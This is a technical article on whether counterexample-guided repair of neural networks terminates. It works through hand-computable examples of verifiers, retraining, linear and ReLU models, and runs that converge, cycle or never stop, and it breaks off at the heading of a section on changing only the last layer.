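# Termination and convergence of counterexample-guided neural network repair

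## The repair loop as an optimization problem with infinitely many constraints

Counterexample-guided repair changes a trained neural network until it obeys a stated rule on every input the rule covers. In each pass of the repair loop, a program called a verifier either finds an input on which the network breaks the rule or proves that there are none. If it finds one, a retraining step adjusts the network's weights so that the network behaves correctly on that input, and the loop repeats. Engineers want this kind of repair for networks in aircraft control or medical diagnosis, where good average performance on test data can hide a rare and dangerous mistake.

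In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) treated the loop as a way to solve an optimization problem with infinitely many constraints. They proved that it stops for some simple models and built examples in which it runs forever. They could not determine whether it always stops in the most common practical case, a neural network with a rule about a bounded set of inputs, and that question is still open.

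### A small network and one property

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, explain their repair method on a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden neurons apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

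h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

The network assigns the label with the larger output. On the input (3, 4), the hidden values are 0 and 2 and the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network assigns label 2. Suppose label 1 is correct for every input with x₁ between 3 and 4 and x₂ between 4 and 5, including (3, 4).

That demand is a specification, which consists of a set of inputs (here a square) and the outputs the network may give on them (here those with y₁ ≥ y₂). Real specifications often have the same form in more dimensions. For example, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. A counterexample, such as (3, 4) here, is an input in the set on which the network gives an output that is not allowed.

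A satisfaction function, f_Sat, expresses the rule as a number that is non-negative exactly when the output is allowed. One such function here is y₁ − y₂. Everywhere on the square, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals 2x₁ − x₂, so this function equals −2(2x₁ − x₂). Its value is −4 at (3, 4) and −8 at (4, 4). The latter is its minimum on the square, so (4, 4) is the most-violating counterexample. Several satisfaction functions can express the same rule, and the choice among them can change which input is most-violating.

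Verification now becomes a minimization. Write θ for the network's weights, net_θ(x) for its output on input x, and X for the input set:

minimize f_Sat(net_θ(x)) over all x in X.

The network satisfies the specification exactly when this minimum is zero or more. Mixed-integer linear programming can find the minimum exactly for ReLU networks, but the verification problem is NP-complete and the running time can grow exponentially with network size.

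### Repair and its relaxation

A repaired network should also still do its job. Let J(θ) measure how much worse the network has become, for example through its training loss or through the distance between the new weights and the old ones. The repair problem is then:

minimize J(θ) over all weights θ, subject to f_Sat(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Each of the infinitely many inputs in the square contributes one constraint. Mathematicians call a problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints a semi-infinite program. Boetius and colleagues use the term robust optimization problem.

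Suppose that repair of the small network can change only a bias b, which is added to y₁ and starts at zero, and let J = |b|. The constraints then require b ≥ 2(2x₁ − x₂) at every point of the square. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 8 at (4, 4), so the best repair is b = 8.

For a large network nobody can read off the decisive point like this. The loop works with a finite list of stored counterexamples x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ and solves a problem with N constraints:

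minimize J(θ) over all weights θ, subject to f_Sat(net_θ(x⁽ⁱ⁾)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This is a relaxation of the repair problem. It keeps some of the constraints and drops the rest, so all weights that the full problem allows are still allowed, usually along with many others. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Retrain: find weights that minimize J while satisfying the constraint for every input on the list.
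3. Verify: search X for an input on which f_Sat is negative for these weights.
4. If no such input exists, stop and return the weights.
5. Otherwise add the input to the list and go back to step 2.

With an empty list, the small network keeps b = 0. If the verifier returns (3, 4), retraining sets b = 4. At (4, 4) the satisfaction function is still 4 − 8 = −4, so the verifier can return that point, and retraining raises b to 8. The minimum over the square is now zero and the loop stops. The loop used only two of the infinitely many constraints, and the one at (4, 4) would have been enough.

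The objective J went from 0 to 4 to 8. If each retraining finds a true minimum, J never decreases between rounds, because each round only adds a constraint, and it never exceeds its value at the final solution. The loop approaches that solution from outside the set of correct networks, so stopping it early leaves a network that still breaks the rule somewhere. Optimization researchers knew this strategy, called the exchange method, before anyone applied it to neural networks.

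### Worst-case loss instead of constraints

Another way to write the problem drops J and the constraints and attacks the largest violation directly:

minimize over θ the maximum over x in X of −f_Sat(net_θ(x)).

The inner maximization is the verification problem with the sign of the objective reversed. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attacker has perturbed, has the same min-max form, with the training loss in place of the violation.

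The two forms can give different answers. In the small network the worst violation is 8 − b, so the min-max form has no minimum, because raising b always lowers the violation further. If violations below zero count as zero, every b from 8 upwards is equally good in the min-max form, while the constrained form still has b = 8 as its only solution. If no weights satisfy the specification, the constrained form has no solution, but the min-max form can still give the network with the smallest worst violation.

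In practice, people often combine the two and minimize J plus some multiple λ of the worst violation. For the small network, with negative violations counted as zero, the best choice is b = 8 when λ is greater than 1. When λ is less than 1, it is b = 0, which leaves the network as faulty as it was. Because the violation is only one term in the sum, a low total does not prove that the network satisfies the specification.

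### Kinds of counterexample search

Step 3 of the loop hides a good deal of variety, because tools differ in what they can find and what they can prove.

| Search | If a counterexample exists | If none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal verifier | Returns a most-violating one | Proves it |
| Early-exit verifier | Returns the first one it meets | Proves it |
| Falsifier | May find one or miss it | Cannot prove it |
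| Incomplete verifier | May report a real one, a false one or "unknown" | May prove it, report a false one or answer "unknown" |

Most available verifiers are early-exit verifiers, since a single counterexample of any size is enough to show that a network violates its specification. Falsifiers gain speed by giving up the ability to prove anything, and incomplete verifiers gain it by approximating the network. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts from an incomplete verifier. When this verifier fails to prove the property, the result is inconclusive, because the region where it suspects violations may contain no true counterexample. A spurious counterexample is an input that a tool reports as a violation but on which the real network behaves correctly.

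The words "sound" and "complete" have two meanings in this literature. Applied to a proof procedure, "sound" means that a verdict of "safe" is always right, and "complete" means that the procedure can prove every safe network safe. Boetius and colleagues instead apply both words to the search for counterexamples. A search is sound if the values it computes are valid upper bounds on the minimum of f_Sat, so that every counterexample it reports is real. It is complete if it always finds a counterexample when one exists, which makes a "safe" verdict sound in the first sense. In their paper, "sound but incomplete" describes a falsifier, which may miss counterexamples. Elsewhere it usually describes a tool whose proofs are reliable but whose counterexamples may be spurious.

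### Why the result is optimal if the loop stops

Suppose the loop stops with weights θ*. The verifier has shown that f_Sat is at least zero on all of X, so θ* meets every constraint of the full repair problem. Retraining chose θ* as a minimizer of J among all weights that satisfy the stored constraints. Any weights that the full problem allows also satisfy the stored constraints, so none of them can have a lower J, and θ* therefore solves the full problem.

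Boetius and colleagues point out that the same proof works for local minimizers, meaning weights that no nearby weights improve on. The proof does not depend on which counterexamples the verifier returns, so an early-exit verifier is good enough. The final check must still prove that no counterexamples remain, which a falsifier cannot do by failing to find one.

How close the final network comes to the best repair depends on how well the retraining step minimizes J. If retraining stops at the first weights that satisfy the stored constraints, as ordinary gradient training may well do, the final network still satisfies the specification but may be far from the best repair. If retraining comes within ε of the lowest possible J for the stored constraints, the final network's J is also within ε of the best repair's. Goldberger and colleagues reach the minimum, up to a small numerical tolerance,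 by changing only one layer and using a verifier to search for the smallest change. Their result is therefore guaranteed to be minimal, within that tolerance, only among changes to that layer.

### Stopping, converging, cycling and stalling

All of this is conditional on the loop stopping, or terminating, after finitely many rounds. A run can go wrong in several ways.

The repair loop can converge without terminating. In the small network, an early-exit verifier might return (3, 4), then (3.5, 4), (3.75, 4) and (3.875, 4). Retraining sets b to 6, then 7, then 7.5, and each round halves the distance to 8 but never reaches it. Accepting violations below a small tolerance could end this run with b close to 8. Other sequences are worse. If the counterexamples push b to 6, 6.5, 6.75 and so on, b approaches 7, where the reported violations have shrunk to zero but the violation at (4, 4) is still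 1.

A run cycles if it returns to weights it has already tried. This cannot happen when the loop keeps every counterexample and enforces each one strictly, because all later weights must be correct on the inputs where earlier weights failed. Cycling becomes possible when retraining discards old counterexamples or only penalizes errors on them, because correcting one fault can then reintroduce another.

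A repair loop stalls when its rounds continue, or a single call never returns, without progress towards the specification. Goldberger and colleagues encountered a stall when they tried to repair a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the network produced by the third modification. Retraining can also stall, for instance where f_Sat is flat and its gradient gives no direction for improvement. Another kind of stall occurs when the weights grow without limit while the violation stays the same size.

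### Origins of the loop

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early version of the repair loop in 2010. As decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) explains, their verifier checks a simplified network built so that if it is safe, the real one is too. When the simplified network produces a spurious counterexample, the verifier makes the simplification more accurate and tries again. The repair version also adds the spurious counterexample to the training data and retrains, on the theory that a weak spot in the simplified network may indicate one in the real network. Pulina and Tacchella tested this on a robot arm, using a network with three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, small enough that retraining in every round takes very little computation. The retrained network's outputs stayed closer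 to the safe range.

Boetius and colleagues credit Goldberger and colleagues with the first algorithm close to the five steps above. By then, program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, had used a similar loop for over a decade. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes a method in which a programmer leaves holes in a program for the computer to fill with constants. One component proposes constants that work on a small set of test inputs, a second looks for an input on which the completed program fails, and that input is added to the set. Control engineers have since applied the method to neural networks. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a learner that fits a network to finitely many points and a verifier that checks the result over the whole domain.

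### Why the termination proof from program synthesis fails here

In program synthesis, a short proof shows that the loop stops. Each new counterexample must differ from all the stored ones, because the current program already works on those. If there are M possible inputs, the loop can therefore find at most M counterexamples. Each counterexample also eliminates at least the program that failed on it, so K candidate programs allow at most K failures. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) bounds the number of rounds by the larger of M and K, but each bound holds on its own, so the smaller one also works.

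These bounds are often extremely large, but the loop usually finishes long before it reaches them. For one sketch of the AES cipher, it found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying only 600 candidates. Without a finite bound, however, the loop can run forever. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a hole that must be filled with a whole number whose binary digits alternate without end. No such number exists, but if the number's size is unlimited, the loop never rules one out.

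Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked whether better counterexamples help when the set of candidate programs is infinite. They found that the loop succeeds on exactly the same sets of programs whether the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples or always returns the smallest one under a fixed order. Their inputs are natural numbers, but with real-valued inputs the choice of counterexample can determine whether the loop stops, even for a linear model.

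Boetius and colleagues note that the termination results from program synthesis apply only to finite input domains. A square of real numbers contains infinitely many points, so there is no finite M. Each counterexample in the sequence (3.5, 4), (3.75, 4), (3.875, 4) is new, as the counting argument requires, but the sequence can continue forever. The possible values of b also form a continuum, so counting candidates does not prove termination either.

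Computers store only finitely many numbers, but counting them doesn't give a useful termination proof. The small square contains about nine trillion inputs in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and an image with hundreds of pixels has so many possible values that the bound is useless. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, so the count doesn't apply to them. A useful proof needs some other finite set that the counterexamples must come from. For example, if a linear model breaks the rule on a box, some corner of the box is always a most-violating counterexample, and a box has only finitely many corners.

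## Linear models and single neurons: where the loop stops and three ways to break it

For a linear model, the corners of the input set are enough to prove that the repair loop stops. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop stops for every repair problem in which the constraint g(θ, x) = f_Sat(net_θ(x)) is linear in the input x, apart from a constant term, and the input set X is a closed convex polytope. Such a polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as an interval, a triangle or a box. The theorem also requires an optimal verifier and retraining that satisfies the constraint at all stored counterexamples.

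### Why a repeated corner ends the run

For fixed weights, the verifier minimizes a linear function over the polytope. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and the function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. This average cannot be lower than the smallest corner value, so some corner attains the minimum. Retraining changes the function but not the polytope, so the verifier returns a corner from the same finite list in every round.

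Suppose the verifier returns a corner v for the second time. Retraining has enforced g(θ, v) ≥ 0 since the first time. Because g is lowest at v, the constraint holds on all of X, and the loop stops. If the polytope has V corners, the verifier can therefore find at most V counterexamples.

A model with two weights shows the proof at work. Let θ₁ be the height of a straight line at x = 0 and θ₂ its height at x = 1, and require the line to have a height of at least 1 everywhere in between:

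θ₁(1 − x) + θ₂x − 1 ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1].

The objective J is the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂²), so retraining picks the smallest weights that satisfy the counterexamples found so far. The loop starts at (0, 0), where the line is too low by 1 at every x. If the verifier returns x = 0, retraining moves the weights to (1, 0). The line is then lowest at x = 1, where it is still too low by 1, and adding that point gives (1, 1). The line now has height 1 throughout, so the loop stops after two counterexamples, one at each end of the interval.

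At (0, 0) every input was equally bad, so an optimal verifier could also have returned x = 1/2. The published proof assumes that the verifier returns a corner, but the theorem still holds when several points tie for the minimum. The points where a linear function is lowest on a polytope form a complete face, which can be a corner, an edge, a side or the whole polytope. If the same face is returned twice, it contains a stored counterexample at which the constraint already holds, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. A polytope has finitely many faces. A square, for example, has nine: four corners, four edges and the square itself.

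The theorem holds for any J, and the constraint may depend on the weights in any way. It therefore covers linear regression, linear support vector machines (classifiers that separate two groups with a flat boundary) and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. A deep linear network's output is linear in the input, although it contains products of weights from different layers, which may make retraining hard. Termination doesn't require retraining to minimize J, because the proof uses only the stored constraints.

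A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The verifier never has to list them, since it can find the worst corner by checking the sign of each input's coefficient and picking the lower or upper end accordingly. But the theorem gives no better limit on the number of rounds than the number of corners, which is too large to be useful for an image of this size.

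### A single neuron on a box

A neuron with a ReLU or sigmoid activation is not linear, but a similar proof works because the neuron is element-wise monotone. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier is a single sigmoid neuron. Boetius and colleagues call a function element-wise monotone if it never switches between increasing and decreasing when one input varies and the others stay fixed. Whether it increases or decreases may depend on the values of the other inputs. For example, the product x₁x₂ rises with x₁ when x₂ is positive and falls when x₂ is negative.

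If such a function is continuous and the input set is a box, some corner is again a most-violating input. To find it, we start from any point where the function is lowest and move along one coordinate at a time, holding the others fixed. The function does not increase in at least one of the two directions, so we move that way until we reach the side of the box. After one move per coordinate, the point is at a corner and the function is still at its lowest value.

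The walk works only if the sides of the box line up with the coordinate axes. On the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the function −x₁x₂ is element-wise monotone but has its minimum at (1/2, 1/2), in the middle of a side. A single neuron doesn't need this condition, because its output depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, which has its extremes at corners on every polytope.

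Termination now follows as in the linear case, with one extra assumption: when several inputs tie for the worst violation, the verifier must return a corner. Boetius and colleagues consider this a weak assumption, since the walk turns any most-violating input into a corner at little cost. The loop does need the step, however. Take one ReLU neuron whose single weight t appears in two places:

y = ReLU(t + 1/4 − x) + t − 1/4, with x in [0, 1], the rule y ≥ 0 and J = |t|.

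The best repair is t = 1/4. At t = 0, the output is −1/4 for every x from 1/4 to 1, so all these inputs tie for the largest violation. If the verifier returns the corner x = 1, retraining immediately sets t to 1/4. If it returns the left end of the flat stretch each time, the counterexamples are 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, and retraining sets t to 1/8, 3/16, 7/32 and so on. Each round halves the distance to 1/4, so the loop never stops, even though every counterexample has the largest violation in its round.

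### What the corners are worth in a database

Corners also make a better repair method possible, at least for small linear models. *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* (Tan, Zhu and Guo, 2021) studies learned indexes for databases. An index uses a record's key to find where the record is stored, usually with a search tree. A learned index instead predicts the position with a few small models. In the version studied in the paper, a small neural network assigns each key to one of ten linear regression models, which then predicts the position.

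The database can find its records reliably only if the prediction is never off by more than a known number of places, ε. Earlier learned indexes tested all stored keys and replaced any model that failed with a search tree. They did not check the predictions for keys outside the database, and a query for all records between two values may well start or end at such a key.

Tan and colleagues' tool, Ouroboros, uses a verifier to check every possible key. When the verifier finds a bad prediction, Ouroboros works out where the key would be inserted, adds the key and that position to the training data, and refits the model. They tested it on 190,000 random integers, starting with ε = 100 and raising ε by 50 for any model that still failed after five retrainings. Six of the ten linear models passed without retraining. Three more passed at ε = 150 after six retrainings each, and the last passed at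 ε = 200 after 13. Tan and colleagues state that the procedure is not guaranteed to succeed.

The termination theorem does not apply to Ouroboros, because its retraining step need not satisfy the constraint at the stored counterexamples. Each line is a least-squares fit to roughly 19,000 keys, so adding one data point hardly moves it. The same corner can therefore be a counterexample again in later rounds.

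Boetius and colleagues eliminated the loop. Their specification has one property for each key, which requires any number between the two neighboring keys to get a predicted position within ε of the key's own. The input set of each property is an interval, and a straight line is always furthest from a fixed position at one of the interval's two ends. Constraints at the two ends are therefore equivalent to the infinitely many constraints across the interval. Repair then means minimizing the squared error, a quadratic function of slope and intercept, under a finite list of linear constraints. Standard software solves this quadratic program exactly, either returning the best line that meets the bound or reporting that no such line exists.

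They compared this with Ouroboros and with SpecRepair, an earlier repair tool that adds a penalty for violations to the training loss. The test set was 100 regression models from ten random datasets. The success rates include models that met the bound from the start.

| Method | Error bound ε = 100 | Error bound ε = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

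Quadratic programming is exact, so no straight line could repair the models it failed on, 28 at the tighter bound (ε = 100) and three at the looser one. The program required an extra margin of 0.01 of a position to guard against rounding errors. Of the 72 repairable models at ε = 100, SpecRepair repaired 58 and Ouroboros repaired 30.

The gap is weak evidence about whether the two loops would eventually have stopped. Boetius and colleagues allowed SpecRepair two rounds and Ouroboros five, the limit that Tan and colleagues had used before relaxing the bound. Boetius and colleagues also had to write their own version of Ouroboros because the original code was not public. Their version did worse than the original had on its single dataset, where six of ten lines met the bound of 100 at once. The comparison does not cover the later version of Ouroboros that Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) described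 in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*.

### Counterexamples that creep

With an early-exit verifier, the loop can run forever even on a linear model with a single weight. In an example from Boetius and colleagues, the model computes θ − x, the inputs range from 0 to 1, the output must not be negative, and J = |θ|. The solution is θ = 1. An optimal verifier returns x = 1 in the first round, retraining sets θ to 1, and the loop stops.

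An early-exit verifier may return any x greater than θ. Suppose that in round n it returns

xₙ = 1/2 − 1/(n + 2),

which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Retraining raises θ exactly to the latest counterexample and no further, since a larger θ would cost more. The next number in the sequence is slightly larger, so it is a valid counterexample again. The weight creeps towards 1/2 and never gets there, and even 1/2 would be wrong, because the output at x = 1 would still be −1/2.

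The reported violations still shrink towards zero, as they did when the bias b approached 7 instead of 8. In round n the reported violation is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so a loop with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept the weights in the ninth round, when θ is 0.4 and the real worst violation is 0.6.

A ReLU neuron that computes ReLU(θ − x + 2), with the rule that its output must be at least 2, behaves the same way on these inputs, as does any larger network that contains such a neuron and keeps the rest fixed. The example depends on a retraining step that only just satisfies each constraint. If retraining had to clear every counterexample by a fixed margin, θ would rise by at least that margin in each round and the run would end. *Relaxed cutting plane method for solving linear semi-infinite programming problems* (1998) likewise gives a convergence proof for linear semi-infinite programs in which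 each added point only has to violate the constraints to a certain degree.

The choice of counterexample matters here, although it made no difference in Jha and Seshia's earlier result on program synthesis. The longer version of their work, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015), explains why. In it, the learner can query the verifier about candidates that the learner constructs. Given an arbitrary counterexample c, which is a natural number, the learner can test 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds the smallest counterexample, which takes at most about c queries. No such search works on an interval of real numbers, where infinitely many candidates for the worst input lie between any counterexample and the end of the interval.

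The example rules out a general guarantee, but it does not make failure likely. There is no reason to expect a real verifier to produce this sequence, and Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of such a run in their experiments on networks.

### Inputs without a bound

Even an optimal verifier can lead the loop astray when the inputs have no upper limit. Boetius and colleagues prove this first for a network with one input x, one weight θ and two outputs:

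y₁ = ReLU(−θ), y₂ = ReLU(θ − x)

The rule is y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1 for every real number x, and the objective to minimize is J = ReLU(−θ), which is zero whenever θ ≥ 0. No θ ≥ 0 satisfies the rule, because y₁ is then zero and y₂ is also zero at every x ≥ θ. Every θ ≤ −1 satisfies it, because y₁ alone is then at least 1. The best repair is therefore θ = −1, where J = 1.

The loop moves θ steadily away from the solution. Retraining without constraints might choose θ = 0. Every x ≥ 0 then violates the rule by 1, the largest possible amount, and the verifier might return x = 0. Correcting the output at this input requires either θ ≥ 1, where J can be 0, or θ ≤ −1, where J is at least 1. Retraining minimizes J, so it chooses from the first range, say θ = 1. Now x = 1 is a counterexample with the largest possible violation, and θ moves to 2, then 3, and so on without end. Throughout the run, J stays at 0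 and the worst violation stays at 1.

This proof assumes that retraining finds a global minimum of J. The solution θ = −1 is a local minimum in every round after the first, so a method that can stop at local minima would end the run if it reached θ = −1.

In the paper's main version, the network has two weights, with y₁ = ReLU(θ₁θ₂) and y₂ = ReLU(θ₁x + θ₂), and J is again y₁. Setting θ₁ = −1 gives the smaller network and its runaway behaviour, but many other weights also make J zero, and the outcome depends on which ones retraining returns. If θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ ≥ 1, y₂ equals θ₂ for every input, which is large enough, so the loop stops. If J stays at zero and θ₁ is never exactly zero, the loop never stops, although θ₁ may shrink towards zero so that the weights converge to a solution.

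Boetius and colleagues also asked which existing retraining methods would follow the runaway path. Ordinary training is unlikely to make θ₁ exactly zero, so a bad starting point is plausible. Methods that retrain by gradient descent, among them Ouroboros, SpecRepair and Pulina and Tacchella's original loop, would instead stall on the first counterexample, because the worst counterexamples lie where f_Sat is flat. The method of Goldberger and colleagues needs no gradient because it computes new weights with a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver's internal heuristics determine which of the possible weights it returns, and if it increases only θ₂, the loop runs forever.

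The network with two weights is unusual because it multiplies one weight by the other. Boetius and colleagues found the same runaway in a conventional ReLU network with two hidden neurons and two outputs, but only when repair may change only one bias. They have no example of this in a conventional network when retraining adjusts all the weights together.

Limiting the inputs is enough to make the loop stop in the one-weight network. If x cannot exceed 10, each round still raises θ by at least 1, and once θ reaches 11 the second output is at least 1 for every allowed input. The loop then stops with J = 0, a better result than θ = −1 gives. Specifications for real systems nearly always have such limits. One safety rule for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks covers all distances above a threshold, with no stated upper bound, but each network only accepts inputs from a bounded range.

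### Discarding old counterexamples

Both termination proofs require the loop to keep its earlier constraints, because a repeated corner ends the run only if its constraint is still in force. The straight line from the beginning of this section shows what happens otherwise. Its rule was θ₁(1 − x) + θ₂x − 1 ≥ 0 on [0, 1], and a loop that stored both counterexamples reached the solution (1, 1).

Suppose the loop keeps only the latest counterexample. With x = 0 stored, the smallest weights are (1, 0), and the worst violation is at x = 1. The loop replaces x = 0 with x = 1, and retraining, no longer constrained at x = 0, returns (0, 1). The worst violation is then at x = 0, so the next retraining returns (1, 0) again, and the weights alternate between these two points forever.

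| Round | Constraint kept | Weights | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 | (1, 0) | 1, at x = 1 |
| 2 | x = 1 | (0, 1) | 1, at x = 0 |
| 3 | x = 0 | (1, 0) | 1, at x = 1 |

The verifier is optimal, the model is linear, the input set is an interval and retraining finds the exact minimum every time. This run differs from the one that stopped after two counterexamples only in the missing constraint. When the loop keeps every counterexample, J rises from 0 to 1 to √2, but here it stays at 1, below its value at any correct solution.

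The loop can still cycle with a somewhat larger memory. Suppose a model has n weights and must satisfy θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ ≥ 1 for all non-negative inputs that add up to 1. The corners of this input set are the points where one input is 1 and the others are 0, and the smallest correct weights are all 1. If the loop remembers only the latest n − 1 corners, retraining sets the missing corner's weight to zero. The verifier returns that corner, the loop drops the oldest one to make room, and retraining then sets the dropped corner's weight to zero. The loop goes through n different sets of weights and then repeats them.

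Published repair methods usually avoid this by storing every counterexample. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to controllers that learn by trial and error. Each round adds the new counterexamples to the old ones, and the loop ends only when the controller handles all of them safely. Ordinary training on a stream of fresh counterexamples does not keep the earlier ones.

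Limited memory also matters in program synthesis. Jha and Seshia compared learners that store all examples with learners that have a fixed amount of storage. If the verifier reports only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far, a learner with unlimited storage can no longer find some programs. A learner with fixed storage, however, can find some programs that it could not find with arbitrary counterexamples. Whether this verifier returns a counterexample depends on earlier examples, so the learner can use the verifier's answers to reconstruct what it did not store.

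### The entry that remains open

Boetius and colleagues collected their results in a table. For every result, they assume that the loop keeps its counterexamples and that retraining satisfies every stored constraint.

| Model | Specification | Verifier | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Linear satisfaction function, inputs from a polytope | Optimal | Yes |
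| Linear classifier, single ReLU neuron | Linear satisfaction function, inputs from a box | Optimal, prefers corners | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded input set | Optimal | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded input set | Optimal | No |
| Any | Any | Early-exit | No |

"No" means that at least one run goes on forever. Many other runs of the same kind stop, as the network with two weights shows.

Neither argument settles the open entry. The proof by corners already fails with two hidden neurons. The sum ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(θ − x) equals the distance between x and θ, so it is lowest at x = θ, which can be anywhere inside the interval. When retraining changes θ, the worst input moves with it, so the counterexamples need not come from a finite list. The runaway example does not carry over either, because its counterexamples must grow without limit and the input set is bounded. A proof that the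 loop can run forever would need counterexamples that crowd together inside the set while each remains the worst one for its round.

Termination can be guaranteed under stronger assumptions, for instance when the weights are bounded and retraining enforces a margin. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) still cite Boetius and colleagues to show that repair by fine-tuning a network isn't guaranteed to stop or make progress. Their own method has a termination proof. It repairs controllers that divide all possible situations into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each, and it chooses every replacement from a finite list of actions.

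## ReLU networks: when finitely many linear pieces force the loop to stop

A ReLU network with fixed weights divides its input space into finitely many polytopes and is linear on each of them. If the satisfaction function is linear and the input set is a polytope, some corner of one of these pieces is always a most-violating input, for the same reason as in a linear model. This is enough to prove that the repair loop stops if the repair method keeps the pieces in place, but not if retraining can move them.

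### Linear pieces and their number

A hidden ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. All inputs that give the same pattern of on and off neurons form one piece, or linear region. Inside a piece, each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so the network reduces to a chain of linear functions. A network with m hidden neurons has at most 2ᵐ pieces because there are 2ᵐ possible patterns.

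With few inputs, most of these patterns never occur. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and m lines cut the plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. Ten neurons therefore give at most 56 pieces, although they have 1,024 possible patterns. For n inputs, the bound is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n).

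Extra layers can multiply the number of linear pieces. A second layer of ten neurons can cut each of the 56 pieces into at most 56 parts, so the network has at most 3,136 pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2014 formula by Montúfar and colleagues, which implies that some networks of this shape have at least 1,400 pieces. By comparison, a network with all 20 neurons in a single layer has at most 211.

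Finding the exact number of linear regions in a given network is computationally hard, as *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports exact counts for digit-recognition networks, but these had only 22 hidden neurons.

### A kink that retraining keeps moving

A tempting proof of termination is that the network has finitely many pieces, each with finitely many corners, so the verifier can return only finitely many counterexamples. The run then ends the first time a counterexample repeats.

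The argument has a gap because the list of corners belongs to one set of weights. When retraining changes a hidden layer, the boundaries between pieces move, and the next round has a new list. The number of on/off patterns stays finite, but the same pattern can return in every round with its corners in different places. In the experiments in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), boundaries tended to move away from the training points during ordinary training.

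A network with two pieces is enough to make the loop run forever:

y = ReLU(x − t) + ReLU(t − x) + c = |x − t| + c, with x in [0, 1] and the rule y ≥ 0.

Retraining can set c to any real number and t to any number between 0 and 1. The objective is J = |c + 1|, the distance of c from its original value of −1. The graph of the output is a V with its kink at x = t, where the output reaches its minimum, c. The network is therefore correct exactly when c ≥ 0, and the best repair has c = 0 and J = 1.

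Each stored counterexample xᵢ adds the constraint c ≥ −|xᵢ − t|. Retraining keeps c as close to −1 as possible by placing the kink t as far as it can from all stored inputs. The kink is then the worst input again, and the verifier returns it.

| Round | Stored counterexamples | Weights (t, c) | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 after this round | (1, −1) | 1 |
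| 3 | 0, 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 1 | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | (0.125, −0.125) | 0.125 |

After 2ᵏ + 1 counterexamples, neighboring stored inputs lie 2⁻ᵏ apart and the worst violation is 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Reducing the violation below 0.001 takes 513 counterexamples. The values of c and J converge to those of the best repair, while t keeps jumping around the interval.

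A better verifier would not make the loop stop. Any finite list of inputs leaves gaps in the interval, and retraining that minimizes J exactly puts the kink in a gap and sets c below zero. The worst input is also unique in every round, so an optimal verifier has no ties to break.

The example does not settle the open case in which all weights are free, because it ties the biases of the two hidden neurons to a single number t, restricts t to [0, 1] and fixes every other weight except c. The example needs both restrictions on the biases. If t can leave the interval, the weights t = 2 and c = −1 satisfy the rule with J = 0, and a loop that starts at t = 0 finds a solution of this kind after at most two counterexamples. If the biases can differ, the network becomes ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(t − x) + c. With s = 0 and t = 1, its output is 1 + c everywhere, so c = −1 is again enough.

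### Changing only the last layer

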